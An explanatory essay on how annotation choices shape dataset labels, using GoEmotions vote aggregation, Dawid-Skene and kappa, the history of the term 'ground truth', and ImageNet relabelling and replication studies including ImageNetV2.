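# Data annotation as interpretation: why labels are mistaken for ground truth and what relabelling shows

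## How labels are made and why they are taken for ground truth

Data annotation means attaching labels to data, such as the name of an object to a photograph, a diagnosis to a scan, or an emotion to a sentence. Researchers use these labels to train machine-learning systems and later to score them, by counting how often a system's output matches the label. In both uses, people usually call the labels ground truth, meaning the answers that count as correct. Each label was given by an annotator, a person or sometimes another model, in answer to a particular question under particular rules.

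One comment in GoEmotions, a dataset of 58,000 Reddit comments labelled by emotion, reads "Good because I've been waiting since September!" Of the five annotators who read it, one chose excitement and joy, one approval and relief, one approval and desire, one admiration, and one gratitude. The label in the finished dataset is approval. The epidemiologist Kucharski, in *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, took the five readings from the raw data and pointed out that most of the annotators had not chosen the emotion now treated as ground truth.

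*GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure behind this result. Three raters read each comment, and if no two of them shared a label, two more raters read it. For their experiments, the team then deleted every label that only one rater had chosen. The first three raters of the September comment therefore shared no label, and approval survived because a later rater also chose it. A rule requiring a majority, three of the five raters, would have left the comment with no label. But the raters who didn't choose approval may not have rejected it. The instructions told them to choose only emotions they were reasonably confident about, and the person who chose gratitude might well have accepted approval too.

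A second comment, from *go emotions raw*, a copy of the individual votes on the dataset-hosting site Hugging Face, jokes that people who don't wear brown and orange don't matter. Two raters chose neutral, one chose annoyance alone, one chose anger, annoyance and optimism together, and one chose approval. The two-vote rule turns this into "annoyance, neutral". No rater gave that combination, and its two parts conflict, because raters were supposed to choose neutral when they were not certain of any emotion.

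### From raw data to label

Before a counting rule can be applied, someone has to decide what the possible answers are. The GoEmotions team started from psychological research on emotion and ran two pilot rounds, on 3,000 and then 2,000 comments. *GoEmotions*, Google Research's own account, reports that the team considered 56 emotions. The team dropped boredom, doubt and calmness, among others, because raters seldom chose them, confused them with other emotions or could not detect them in text. It added relief and desire, which both appear in the readings of the September comment. The final list had 27 emotions plus neutral. Two or more raters share at least one label on 94 per cent of comments, and Demszky and colleagues acknowledge that pruning the list partly explains this agreement. The extra pair of raters on difficult comments also raised that figure. Three or more raters share a label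 on only 31 per cent of comments.

Choosing which comments to label also involves judgement. The team removed offensive comments, kept those between 3 and 30 tokens long (a token is roughly a word), and trained a pilot model on 2,200 labelled examples to predict the emotion in the rest. The team then removed some of the comments predicted to express common emotions and drew the final set at random from the 315,000 that remained. The pilot model's predictions therefore affected which comments the human raters saw.

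Annotators then receive instructions. GoEmotions raters had to identify the emotion the writer expressed, using a definition and a few examples for each class. They saw neither the author nor the forum. *Emo Pillars* (2025), which still uses the dataset as a benchmark, cites a finding that more of the labels fit a comment when its context is missing. Missing context seems a likely source of the trouble with the September example, since a reader who knew what the writer had been waiting for would have had less to guess. *Discipline and Label* (Smart, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers also pass their definitions to annotators through instructions, and that annotators rarely get a chance to dispute them.

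The 82 annotators were all native English speakers from India. The team defended the choice by citing research in which Indian and American English speakers judged emotion along largely the same dimensions. The stages after annotation are aggregation, which reduces several answers to one label, and release, when the makers decide whether to publish the votes or only the outcome.

Annotators interpret the comment, and researchers also interpret when they define the task. They decide that annoyance and anger are separate emotions, that the writer's feeling matters rather than the reader's, and that two votes are enough for a label. A computer can apply the two-vote rule automatically, but researchers have to use judgement to choose the threshold.

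### Majority vote and the Dawid-Skene model

The most familiar way to combine annotators' answers is majority vote, which keeps only the most frequent label. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) states that this assumes all annotators are equally reliable. A soft version keeps the proportions, so a comment that three of five people find toxic gets 0.6 for toxic and 0.4 for not toxic.

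Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, dropped the assumption that all annotators are equally reliable. They considered a case in which several doctors had taken the same patients' histories, the records differed, and nobody had the true answers to check them against. In their model, every item has one unobserved true class. Each class has a prevalence, which is its share of all items. Each annotator has a table of error rates, which gives the probability of every possible answer for every true class.

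If one knew the error rates, one could work out the probable true classes, and if one knew the true classes, one could count the errors. The EM (expectation-maximization) algorithm alternates between the two. It starts from a rough guess at the true classes, such as the vote shares, and estimates prevalences and error rates from it. With those it recalculates the probability of each class for each item, and it repeats both steps until the numbers settle. The calculation for a single item is:

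probability of class k ∝ prevalence of k × the product, over annotators, of the probability of each one's answer if k is true

Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, work through a case in which two annotators vote for class 1 and a third votes for class 2:

| | If class 1 is true | If class 2 is true |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| First annotator answers 1 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
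| Second annotator answers 1 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Third annotator answers 2 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Product | 0.00975 | 0.0768 |
| Probability after normalising | 0.11 | 0.89 |

Most of the annotators chose class 1, but the model gives it a probability of only 0.11. Class 2 is four times as common, and the first two annotators often mistake it for class 1, while the third seldom mistakes class 1 for class 2. An annotator who answers without regard to the item has no effect on the result, but one with a consistent bias still supplies information, because the model can correct for the bias.

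The Dawid-Skene model can improve on majority vote when items have a true answer. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a simulation with 1,500 two-class items and twelve artificial annotators, of whom five were good, five were mediocre and two were wrong more often than right. Dawid-Skene recovered the true labels with an accuracy six to seven percentage points higher than majority vote. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends Dawid-Skene for combining labels from several language models when each may have its own bias.

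The simulation had true labels because its designers put them there. On real data, the single true class is an assumption, and the algorithm cannot detect when it is false. If approval and gratitude both fit the September comment, a model with one true class can only split its probability between them, and the split will look like doubt about which is right. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) reports this conflict on two sets of safety ratings for chatbot conversations. The aim was to train a model on the whole spread of raters' answers, but Dawid-Skene is designed to recover one class. The multiplication also assumes that annotators make their mistakes independently once the true class is fixed. If an unclear instruction misleads all of them in the same way, the model will assign a high probability to their shared mistake.

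### Cohen's kappa and what agreement measures

Researchers usually check how far annotators agree before they trust the labels. Raw agreement flatters, because people who label at random will sometimes coincide. Cohen's kappa subtracts that part:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

A is the share of items on which two annotators agree. C is the share on which they would agree by chance if each assigned labels at random in their own usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

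Suppose two annotators each mark 20 of 100 comments as toxic and agree on 80 of the 100. By chance, both would say "toxic" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 of the comments and "not toxic" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so chance agreement, C, is 0.68. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. The two agree that 70 comments are not toxic and that 10 are, and each marks 10 more as toxic that the other does not. They therefore agree on only a third of the 30 comments that at least one of them called toxic, which helps explain the low kappa.

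In GoEmotions, kappa ranges from 0.749 for gratitude to 0.095 for grief. For approval, the surviving label for the September comment, it is 0.187. Demszky and colleagues noticed that agreement tended to be highest for emotions with telltale words, such as "thanks" for gratitude.

Passonneau and Carpenter argue that high agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient for correct labels, so a high kappa does not prove that the labels are right. If two annotators are each right 90 per cent of the time and err independently, their kappa is 0.64 when two classes are equally common. It falls to about 0.25 when one class makes up 95 per cent of the items, although the annotators are just as accurate. Two people who always give the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question agree perfectly and have a kappa of 1. Passonneau and Carpenter also raise a practical concern about what they describe as the standard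 procedure. Several annotators label a sample, and once their agreement looks good enough, a single annotator labels each remaining item, so the published kappa describes only a small part of the data.

### How the name came to labels

*On 'ground' truth and why we should abandon the term* (Woodhouse, 2021) traces the history of "ground truth". The Oxford English Dictionary's earliest example is from a poem of 1833, where it means a fundamental truth. The technical sense seems to come from military reconnaissance, where it meant actual conditions on the ground rather than the result of a vote. CIA documents from early 1964 use it for the conditions at a target that an aircraft observes from above, and one of them includes hourly weather reports and flash photographs taken at the site. By 1965 the term had appeared in print in civilian remote sensing, the study of the Earth's surface from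 aircraft and satellites.

In that setting, ground truth came from a second, closer observation by someone who went to the place. Machine learning adopted the term without the visit that had justified it. An annotator who labels a photograph usually has the same pixels as the model. The GoEmotions raters had the same words as the model, and nobody asked the Reddit users what they had felt.

Even in remote sensing, people objected early to the term "ground truth". In a 1972 NASA report, Roger Hoffer wrote that collection errors sometimes made "ground truth" false, and he preferred "surface observations". Woodhouse gives a later example from Greenland, where researchers checked satellite measurements of how much sunlight the ice reflects against weather stations on the surface. A station's sensor covered at most 346 square metres, while a satellite pixel covered about 214,000. The stations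 overestimated the reflectivity of the wider area by up to 10 per cent, so the satellite measurements were better for a climate model. Woodhouse does accept the term for clear-cut classes, such as whether a field is wheat, which a person standing in the field can tell.

Several habits lead people to keep calling labels "ground truth" even when the labels never had such a check. One is leaving out the individual votes. The GoEmotions team released every rating, which is how Kucharski could recount them, but DJL's *Class GoEmotions*, the version in a software library for Java programmers, contains the labels after filtering by agreement. Someone who loads it will see the label "approval" but not the ratings that differed from it.

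Scoring also favours a single label per item, because accuracy is the share of answers that match the key, and a key with five readings per item is awkward to match. The GoEmotions team trained a language model on the filtered labels, and it reached an F1 score of 0.46 (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed labels and wrong ones). Kucharski calculated that this beat 87 per cent of the human annotators at predicting the consensus. The model had trained on the output of the two-vote rule, while the annotators were trying to read a comment and had no reason to guess what the others would say, so its higher score does not make it a better judge of emotion.

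Datasets gradually lose information about how they were labelled as people reuse them. The GoEmotions description page on Hugging Face has a placeholder asking for more information where the annotation process should be, and it lists three annotators. According to the dataset paper, there were 82 raters, with three or five per comment. In *Position*, Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) describe an older case, a popular dataset of mushrooms labelled edible or poisonous. The labels came from a field guide, and the compiler put mushrooms of unknown edibility in the poisonous class. This was a sensible precaution for anyone planning to eat them, but the dataset does not record which mushrooms they were, and researchers have trained classifiers ever since on a "poisonous" class that includes mushrooms of unknown edibility.

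### The argument that every ground truth is constructed

Högberg and colleagues argue from such cases that every ground truth results from a chain of decisions about what to observe, with which instruments, in which categories and on whose authority, and that other decisions would have produced a different ground truth for the same task. They apply this to direct measurement, expert judgement and synthetic data as well as to crowd votes, where it is least surprising. Their example for measurement is a catalogue of fresh craters on Mars. A crater counted as fresh only if the archive held one image from before the impact and one from after it, so some recent craters were probably recorded as not fresh. In another Mars project, a model sorted terrain into 14 types with 74 per cent accuracy. After the researchers merged the types into five, a newly trained model scored 92 per cent. Which set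 of types is right depends on which differences in terrain matter to the people choosing a landing site.

Högberg and colleagues answer four opposing views. They argue that different choices would have produced different reference data, against the view that such data are the best available representation of natural facts. They also point out that medical experts disagree with one another and with their own earlier readings, against the view that an expert is an oracle or a neutral sensor. More data, or more kinds of data, may improve a model's performance but cannot remove the choices, they argue. They accept that documenting the choices takes work, but consider it necessary if people are to use the data properly.

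The second reply is the strongest because it rests on observed disagreement. The first supports a weaker claim than the one in the paper's full title, that no ground truth is an objective truth. A dataset can be right about what it records even if its makers could have recorded something else, just as a crop map can correctly label a wheat field even though its makers might have mapped soil instead. The paper's more modest proposal of "situated reliability" does follow: a label set can be reliable for some uses and unreliable for others, and its makers should say which. Högberg and colleagues call making ground truths a necessary, pragmatic step, and they would like researchers to build more than one for the same problem and compare the results.

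Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) make a more political case in *The Consensus Trap*, a review of 346 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at seven conferences. They conclude that majority vote silences minority views in subjective tasks such as judging toxicity, and cite an experiment in which changing the make-up of a simulated jury altered 14 per cent of the toxicity decisions. They call it a fallacy to treat annotators as noisy sensors whose differences a statistical model should remove. Annotators who fear losing payment guess what the client wants, so the resulting consensus partly reflects the pay rules. They also describe a "documentation debt", the many small labelling decisions that nobody writes down.

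It also finds that annotators, who increasingly check labels proposed by a model, tend to confirm plausible ones because disagreeing takes more effort. Agreement between an annotator and a model is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent readings.

The review is better at showing that these problems occur than how often, because it groups papers by theme and does not estimate rates. More than half of the 346 papers come from two human-computer interaction conferences that attract research on such problems. Another 18 come from NeurIPS, the only large general machine-learning conference in the set, whose papers the reviewers filtered more strictly. Munir and colleagues acknowledge a likely tilt towards Western and English-language research. They also cite a result that volunteers are 1.9 times as accurate as paid workers on specialised data, a figure that can only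 be calculated using a set of reference answers.

A good part of the case for keeping a single reference label is that without a fixed answer key, two teams cannot compare their systems, and nobody can tell a careless annotator from a careful one. Many questions have one answer, and combining judgements works well for them. In 1907 Francis Galton reported on a competition to guess the weight of an ox. The average guess was 1,197 pounds and the ox weighed 1,198. Sometimes the consensus is itself the thing to predict. Kucharski's example is LIBOR, a former benchmark interest rate defined as an average of banks' estimates.

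There was no scale against which to measure the September comment. For such material, Kucharski suggests deciding openly what the model should reproduce: one named expert's judgement, the result of a stated rule, or the whole spread of answers. The last option suits human label variation, which is disagreement where more than one answer is defensible, but it costs more. GoEmotions collected only three ratings for most comments, too few to show much about the spread. In the smaller of the two chatbot safety sets, each conversation had between 104 and 123 raters.

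## What ImageNet's annotators were asked

Labels for objects in photographs also depend on interpretation, though less obviously than labels for the feeling behind a Reddit comment. The best-known collection of such labels is ImageNet, an image database that researchers have used since 2010 to train and compare image-recognition models. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) gives examples of sensible labels that count as wrong. "Stage" fits one ImageNet photograph well, but the official label is "acoustic guitar", and "missile" fits another that is officially labelled "projectile". The official labels aren't false either, but they result from how the ImageNet team chose names, found pictures and questioned annotators.

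### How the search query fixed the label

*ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) took its class names from WordNet, a database of English that groups synonyms into one set per concept and arranges the sets in a hierarchy, with "whippet" below "dog", for instance. WordNet also separates the meanings of a word, so crane the bird and crane the machine became two classes.

For each concept, the team searched several image search engines for its synonyms. To find more pictures of whippets, it also searched for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound", and it translated its queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This produced over 10,000 candidate images per concept on average. Only about one image-search result in ten was accurate at the time, so the team had to discard most of the candidates.

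Deng and colleagues hired people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to filter candidate images. Each annotator saw a set of images with the definition of one concept and a link to its Wikipedia page, and checked whether each image contained an object of that kind. The team wanted varied pictures, so it encouraged annotators to accept images even if the scene was cluttered or the object was partly hidden. An image entered the database if it received a "convincing majority" of the votes.

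The search query had therefore fixed the label before any annotator saw the picture. Annotators could accept or reject a picture found by searching for "acoustic guitar", but they could not relabel it as "stage". They also didn't know what the other classes were. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) likewise notes that the team suggested no alternative labels. An annotator who didn't know that "missile" was a separate class had no reason to reject a picture of a missile when asked whether it showed a projectile.

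The team noticed that some concepts were harder than others and adjusted the number of votes accordingly. For each concept, at least ten people voted on each image in a sample, and the team used their votes to estimate the probability that an image with a given vote count showed the concept. Two votes in favour and none against meant a 0.97 probability that an image showed a cat, but only 0.83 for a Burmese cat. Annotators then voted on each remaining image until the estimated probability passed a set level. This helps when annotators disagree about whether a cat is Burmese, but much less when they all mistake a similar breed for Burmese. The Dawid-Skene model has the same weakness with shared mistakes.

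Most research uses a smaller version of ImageNet, made for the yearly competition described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). It has 1,000 classes, none of which is a subcategory of another, and every image has one "ground truth label". It contains about 1.28 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. Most papers report their scores on the validation images, and the test labels are unpublished. In 2012 the organisers replaced 90 classes with dog breeds to test finer distinctions, bringing the number of breeds to 120.

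Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images by hand and found five errors, which is consistent with the 99.7 per cent precision that Deng and colleagues had measured on the larger database. Precision here is the share of images in a class that belong there. A photograph of a guitar on a stage counts as correct under "acoustic guitar", and would also have counted under "stage" if a search for that term had found it. So the figure could be accurate even if many images had a second correct label, or a better one.

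Cost was a good reason not to ask about every class in every image. With 1,000 classes and 1.4 million images, that would have meant 1.4 billion yes-or-no questions, even with one annotator for each. For a separate object detection competition, the organisers did try to find every object in an image, but they cut the list to 200 classes. They also replaced "potted plant", a class from an older dataset, with "flower pot", because crowd workers did not give accurate answers about the broader class.

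### Selection frequency

For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet and measured annotators' votes by selection frequency. This is the share of annotators who, when shown an image and a proposed class, select the image as containing that class. They kept the task close to the original. Annotators saw a grid of 48 images, one target class and its definition, and were told to ignore "occlusions, other objects, and clutter or text in the scene".

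Images of African elephants tended to have selection frequencies between 0.8 and 1.0. Images of metal nails scored much lower because many annotators took "nail" to mean fingernail. A low selection frequency can come from an ambiguous word as well as from a poor picture.

Each selection frequency is measured for one image and one label, so an image's frequencies need not add up to 1. If all nine people asked accept a photograph as a rifle, and all nine others asked accept it as an assault rifle, both labels score 1. The original procedure could not reveal such cases, because annotators judged each image only against the class whose search query had found it.

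### The "contains" and "classify" questions

Tsipras and colleagues tested what annotators would have said about the other labels. They took 10,000 validation images, ten from each class. Untrained people cannot keep 1,000 classes in mind, so the researchers used ten models to shorten the list. The models' top-1 accuracy ranged from about 57 to 85 per cent. For each image, the researchers collected the five most likely labels from each model and added the official label. Because the models often agreed, this gave about 14 labels per image.

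They then asked annotators ImageNet's original question, which they call the "contains" task, for each of these labels. In a typical grid of 48 images, annotators had to select those containing at least one Lhasa apso, a long-haired Tibetan dog, and were given a definition and a Wikipedia link. Nine people saw each grid, and each was paid 20 cents for it. An image appeared in a different grid for each of its possible labels, so it received a selection frequency for each label.

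Every grid included at least five controls, which were validation images whose official label was the class in question. The researchers discarded about a tenth of the completed grids, mostly because the annotator had selected too few of the controls. This check doesn't catch annotators who select too many images, so it may have raised the number of accepted labels somewhat.

The researchers used the answers to draw up a short list of labels for each image. It always included the official label and usually those that at least half of the annotators had accepted. It could also include less popular labels that were far from the official one in WordNet, since these might name a different object. In roughly 3,100 images, annotators had selected the official label more than twice as often as any other, and the researchers did not examine these images further. They also set aside 150 images in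 which no annotator had accepted the official label, leaving 6,761 images.

In a new task, called "classify", nine annotators saw each selected image with its full short list of labels. They chose every label that matched an object in the image, but only one label per object. If they could not decide between two names for the same object, they had to make their best guess. They also marked the object they judged to be the main one. A car and its wheel counted as two objects, because both labels can be true at once.

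The researchers had to combine answers from annotators who could give the same object different labels. For example, one annotator might select "Scotch terrier" and "soccer ball", while another selects "toy terrier" and "soccer ball". Both have seen a dog and a ball, and differ only about the breed. The researchers looked for ways to group labels by object that avoided merging labels an annotator had treated as separate objects, and gave each object its most popular label. They used majority votes to decide how many objects an image had and which was the main one.

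### Several objects, or several names for one

Of the 10,000 images, 2,156 showed objects from at least two ImageNet classes. Some pairs often appeared together, such as suits with ties and keyboards with space bars. The organisers had made sure that no class was a subcategory of another, but two classes could still appear in the same photograph.

For 650 of the 2,156 images, most annotators chose a main object other than the official label, even though that label was one of their options. The original annotators were not given alternative labels to choose from, and were told to ignore anything else in the picture.

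In answer to the "contains" question, annotators selected some other label at least as often as the official one for nearly 40 per cent of the images. Extra objects explain part of this, but annotators also often accepted several labels for a single object, in some cases as many as ten, although only one could be right. Tsipras and colleagues note that independent groups of annotators had validated the different labels, each in isolation, so nobody had to contradict themselves. The question was also slightly leading, since an annotator looking for assault rifles who sees a rifle is likely to say yes.

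The materials given to annotators sometimes failed to distinguish the classes clearly. Annotators had to separate "maillot" from "maillot, tank suit", and the Wikipedia links for laptop and notebook computers overlapped. On several confusing pairs of classes, even the best models scored below 40 per cent, and no model could tell the two classes apart much better than chance. Tsipras and colleagues suspect that the searches for each class returned images of both, and that the annotators could not separate them.

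With the "classify" question, far fewer labels remained for each main object. Tsipras and colleagues take this as evidence that the original question had caused much of the confusion. They are probably right, but the comparison is not quite fair, because the task's rules caused some of the drop. They counted only labels that at least two annotators had selected, and in the "classify" task each of nine annotators could name only one main object, so at most four labels could get two votes.

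The annotators were not experts either. ImageNet has 24 breeds of terrier, and few untrained people could tell them all apart. The person who posted a photograph of a terrier may have known its breed, in which case the search query would give a better label than nine untrained annotators. Tsipras and colleagues accept that some official labels may be right where their annotators disagreed. This objection applies less to the main-object result when the competing objects are as different as a helmet and a uniform.

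### Why models still predicted "pickelhaube"

A pickelhaube is a spiked helmet once worn by German soldiers, and photographs of one often include a soldier in uniform. For many images labelled "pickelhaube", annotators agreed that the helmet was present but chose "military uniform" as the main object. Models still tended to predict "pickelhaube". Across all images where the annotators' main object differed from the official label, models predicted the official label much more often than if they had picked one of the objects at random.

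The likely reason is that the training images came from the same kind of search. Suppose each of the two classes has 1,000 training images. Of the pickelhaube images, 800 also show a military uniform, but only 20 of the uniform images also show a pickelhaube. Then 820 images show both objects, and 800 of those, or 98 per cent, have the label "pickelhaube". A model that recognises both objects will score best by guessing which search found the photograph, which means answering "pickelhaube" however little of the picture the helmet takes up.

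Tsipras and colleagues inferred this from the pattern of predictions without looking inside the models, so they say only that models probably work this way. The explanation fits the data well, though, and it matters to anyone who uses such a model. The model's answer would satisfy someone searching an archive for rare helmets but not someone who wanted to know what a photograph mainly shows, and that person could not foresee the problem from a high ImageNet score.

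On other images the single label makes models look worse than they are. Top-1 accuracy was at least ten percentage points lower on images with several objects, but the gap almost disappeared when the researchers accepted the label of any object in the picture. The competition had tried to allow for such images by letting each model make five guesses, and this top-5 accuracy is much higher. But among the cases in which a recent model's first guess did not match the label and one of its other four did, only about 20 per cent involved two different objects. Most of the rest were probably ordinary mistakes that the top-5 measure counted as correct.

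### How much of this is error

Some of the official labels seem plainly wrong. Nobody accepted the official label for 150 images in the "contains" task, and nobody chose it for another 119 in the "classify" task. Together these images make up 2.7 per cent of the sample, about eight times the error rate that Russakovsky and colleagues found, although non-experts will have wrongly rejected some correct labels.

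The count of 2,156 images with several objects depends on rules that Tsipras and colleagues had to choose. They counted a wheel as separate from its car, and they counted an object only if a model or the official label had proposed it. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators labelled whatever stood out when they first looked at an image. The paper reports that 33.3 per cent of images have several labels.

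Five readers understood the September comment in different ways, but even one person can give a pickelhaube photograph more than one correct label. The same person can say that the picture contains a pickelhaube, that its main object is a military uniform, and that a complete list would include both. Even for ordinary objects, the correct label depends on the question, and ImageNet's annotators answered only whether the object named in the search was there.

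## Building ImageNet's test set a second time

Tsipras and colleagues asked annotators new questions about ImageNet's existing photographs, whereas Recht and colleagues kept the original question and collected new photographs. Recht and colleagues were replicating the dataset rather than relabelling it, so they left the original images and labels alone and repeated the procedure behind ImageNet's validation images as closely as they could. If a careful repetition produces an equivalent dataset, models should score about the same on both. But 65 of the 67 models they tested scored more than ten percentage points lower on the new images.

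The team had set out to look for overfitting. For years, researchers had chosen models and adjusted their settings according to scores on the same 50,000 validation images. The models might therefore have come to suit those particular images, in which case they would do worse on new ones.

### Repeating the procedure

Nearly all of the original validation images came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, so Recht and colleagues searched Flickr too, using the WordNet synonyms for each class. They used photographs from July 2012 to July 2013, the year after the final release of the original data, and extended the range to July 2014 for classes with too few good images. They avoided the original years, which would have been a closer match, because the ImageNet team might already have taken the best photographs from that period and left the harder ones.

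They also sorted the search results by upload date instead of using Flickr's "relevance" ranking. That ranking may depend on models trained on ImageNet, in which case it would have favoured photographs that such models already recognise. The searches produced 208,145 candidate images.

At least ten Mechanical Turk workers judged each candidate image, in grids like the original ones. Each grid also contained at least six original validation images, three from the target class and three from a similar class. This let the researchers measure selection frequency for old and new images with the same workers. They needed this comparison because the ImageNet team had not published how many votes each class required, and they could not rehire the workers from 2010 to 2012.

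For each class, the researchers sorted the old images into five bands of selection frequency, from 0–0.2 up to 0.8–1, then drew ten new images in about the same proportions. When a band ran out of new images, they used the next higher one. This substitution affected 0.8 per cent of the images and made the new test set slightly easier.

Finally, the researchers compared every chosen image with a sample of old images from the same class. They replaced images that were wrong, blurred, nearly identical to another image or noticeably unlike the old ones. For instance, about half of the new "great white shark" images showed museum models or statues, which were less common in the original set, so the researchers replaced some of them with images of live sharks. The review took 33 rounds, and the researchers acknowledge that some of their decisions were subjective. They ran no models on the images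 until the set was final. When they later tested a model on the saved earlier versions, they found that the review had raised its accuracy by about four points, so the review did not cause the drop. The final test set, known as ImageNetV2, has 10,000 images.

The team also built a new test set of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10, a dataset of photographs 32 pixels square in ten classes such as frog, ship and truck. Paid students had picked the original images from a collection of 80 million, and many images found with the same keywords were still unused. For the new set, one researcher did the students' job and another checked the choices, as the original researchers had done. They matched the share of images from each keyword. The "airplane" class has more images from the keyword "stealth bomber" than from "airliner", so a set dominated by airliners would have been a different test.

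### Three possible sources of a drop

Recht and colleagues split the difference between a model's old and new scores into three parts. The split relies on the accuracy the model would have on an endless supply of images collected by each procedure, old and new. Nobody can measure these two accuracies directly. The table shows the parts in terms of accuracy. The 78 and 67 are close to one model's real scores, while the 76 and 66 are invented for illustration.

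| Part | Difference | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptivity gap | Score on the old test set minus accuracy on endless old-procedure images | 78 − 76 = 2 |
| Distribution gap | Accuracy on endless old-procedure images minus accuracy on endless new-procedure images | 76 − 66 = 10 |
| Generalization gap | Accuracy on endless new-procedure images minus score on the new test set | 66 − 67 = −1 |
| Whole difference | Score on the old test set minus score on the new test set | 78 − 67 = 11 |

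The adaptivity gap comes from using the test images to make choices. If a team tries a hundred settings and publishes the one that scores best on those images, part of that score is luck that will not carry over to other images.

The distribution gap is a systematic difference between what the two procedures collect. It can come from the source of the images, the search terms, the annotators or the rule for turning votes into a dataset, and collecting more images by the same procedures would not remove it.

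The generalization gap here means only random sampling error in the new test set. No one had tuned a model on the new images, so ordinary sampling statistics apply. With 10,000 images, a score should lie within about one point of its long-run value 95 per cent of the time, and within two points 99.99 per cent of the time. Chance therefore cannot explain a drop of 11 points. The remaining possible explanations are the models' adaptation to the old images and a difference between the two collections.

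### Why the scores count against overfitting

Recht and colleagues report that accuracy fell by about 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model, from 2018, fell from 96 to 90 per cent in top-5 accuracy, which placed it between the competition winners of 2013 and 2014.

The order of the models hardly changed, however. For the convolutional networks, the family of models that then dominated image recognition, a straight line predicts the new top-1 accuracy from the old one:

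new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

For ResNet-152, a widely used network, the old accuracy was 78.3 per cent. Multiplying by 1.11 gives 86.9, and subtracting 20.2 gives a prediction of 66.7. The measured accuracy was 67.0. The line does about as well for other models, although it is less accurate for AlexNet, the oldest and weakest network in the table:

| Model | Old accuracy | Predicted new accuracy | Measured new accuracy | Old rank | New rank |
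|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet-large | 82.9 | 71.8 | 72.2 | 1 | 3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 66.7 | 67.0 | 21 | 21 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1 | 65.4 | 65.3 | 30 | 30 |
| MobileNet | 71.0 | 58.6 | 57.4 | 54 | 56 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 42.5 | 44.0 | 64 | 64 |

A slope of 1.11 means that if one model is ten points better than another on the old images, it will be about 11 points better on the new ones. Overfitting should produce a slope below 1, because later models came after more years of tuning on the same images, so more of their apparent progress should be adaptation to those images. If a later model gained ten points on the old set but four came from adaptation, only six would carry over to new images, and the slope would be 0.6. On CIFAR-10, where experiments take little compute and researchers had probably done even more tuning, the slope was 1.69. The best model there lost only three points,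 and the largest losses were among the weakest models.

The slope doesn't exclude every form of overfitting. If tuning, regardless of its amount, raised every model's score on the old images by the same five points, every model would lose those five points on the new images and the slope would stay the same. Recht and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a decisive test would need images from the original collection that someone had kept hidden.

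They came close to such a test by training the network ResNet-50 five times. Each time they held back a different 50,000 of the original training images and trained on the validation images instead. Top-5 accuracy was about 92.6 per cent on the held-back images, 92.5 on the validation images and 84.7 on the new test set. So the much-used validation images were no easier than other images from the original project. The comparison isn't perfect, since researchers also design models to do well on the training images.

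Later evidence supports the same conclusion. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) cites a study of a hundred competitions on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning contests, where the organisers did have fresh test data from the same distribution. The study found little sign of overfitting. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) deliberately chose models' settings by their test scores, which textbooks forbid. They trained 36,000 models on five small benchmarks. On CIFAR-10, this gained nothing in 48 per cent of runs, nearly always because a separate validation set would have picked the same settings. The average gain was about half the ordinary variation between runs, and model rankings barely changed. Each run compared only 30 settings, far fewer than a whole field tries in a decade, so the experiment makes heavy overfitting less plausible but doesn't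 measure how much occurred on ImageNet.

Models developed since 2018 still score lower on the new ImageNet test set than on the original. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) tested 36 models that were not trained only on ImageNet, most of them trained to match images with text. They averaged 79 per cent on the original validation images and 72 per cent on the new ones. This seven-point drop is smaller than the 2019 line implies, which would have put their score on the new images at about 67.5 per cent.

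### Three test sets from the same candidates

If adaptation explains little of the drop, the old and new images must differ systematically. To find out how much the selection of images could matter, Recht and colleagues built two more test sets from the same pool of Flickr candidates, changing only the rule for using the annotators' votes. All three sets have ten images per class, and the researchers reviewed each set by hand to remove wrong labels.

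| Version | Images chosen for each class | Mean selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy from the original set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency | Same spread of selection frequencies as the old images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Threshold0.7 | Images with a selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| TopImages | The ten images with the highest selection frequency | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

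The results discussed so far are for MatchedFrequency. On Threshold0.7 most of the drop disappears, and on TopImages the models do better than on the original validation set. Changing the rule for choosing images moved average accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks when AlexNet and a few small models of similar accuracy are excluded. If one reader saw only that models scored two points higher on "a new ImageNet test set", and another saw only that they scored 12 points lower, the two would draw opposite conclusions about how well the models cope with new images.

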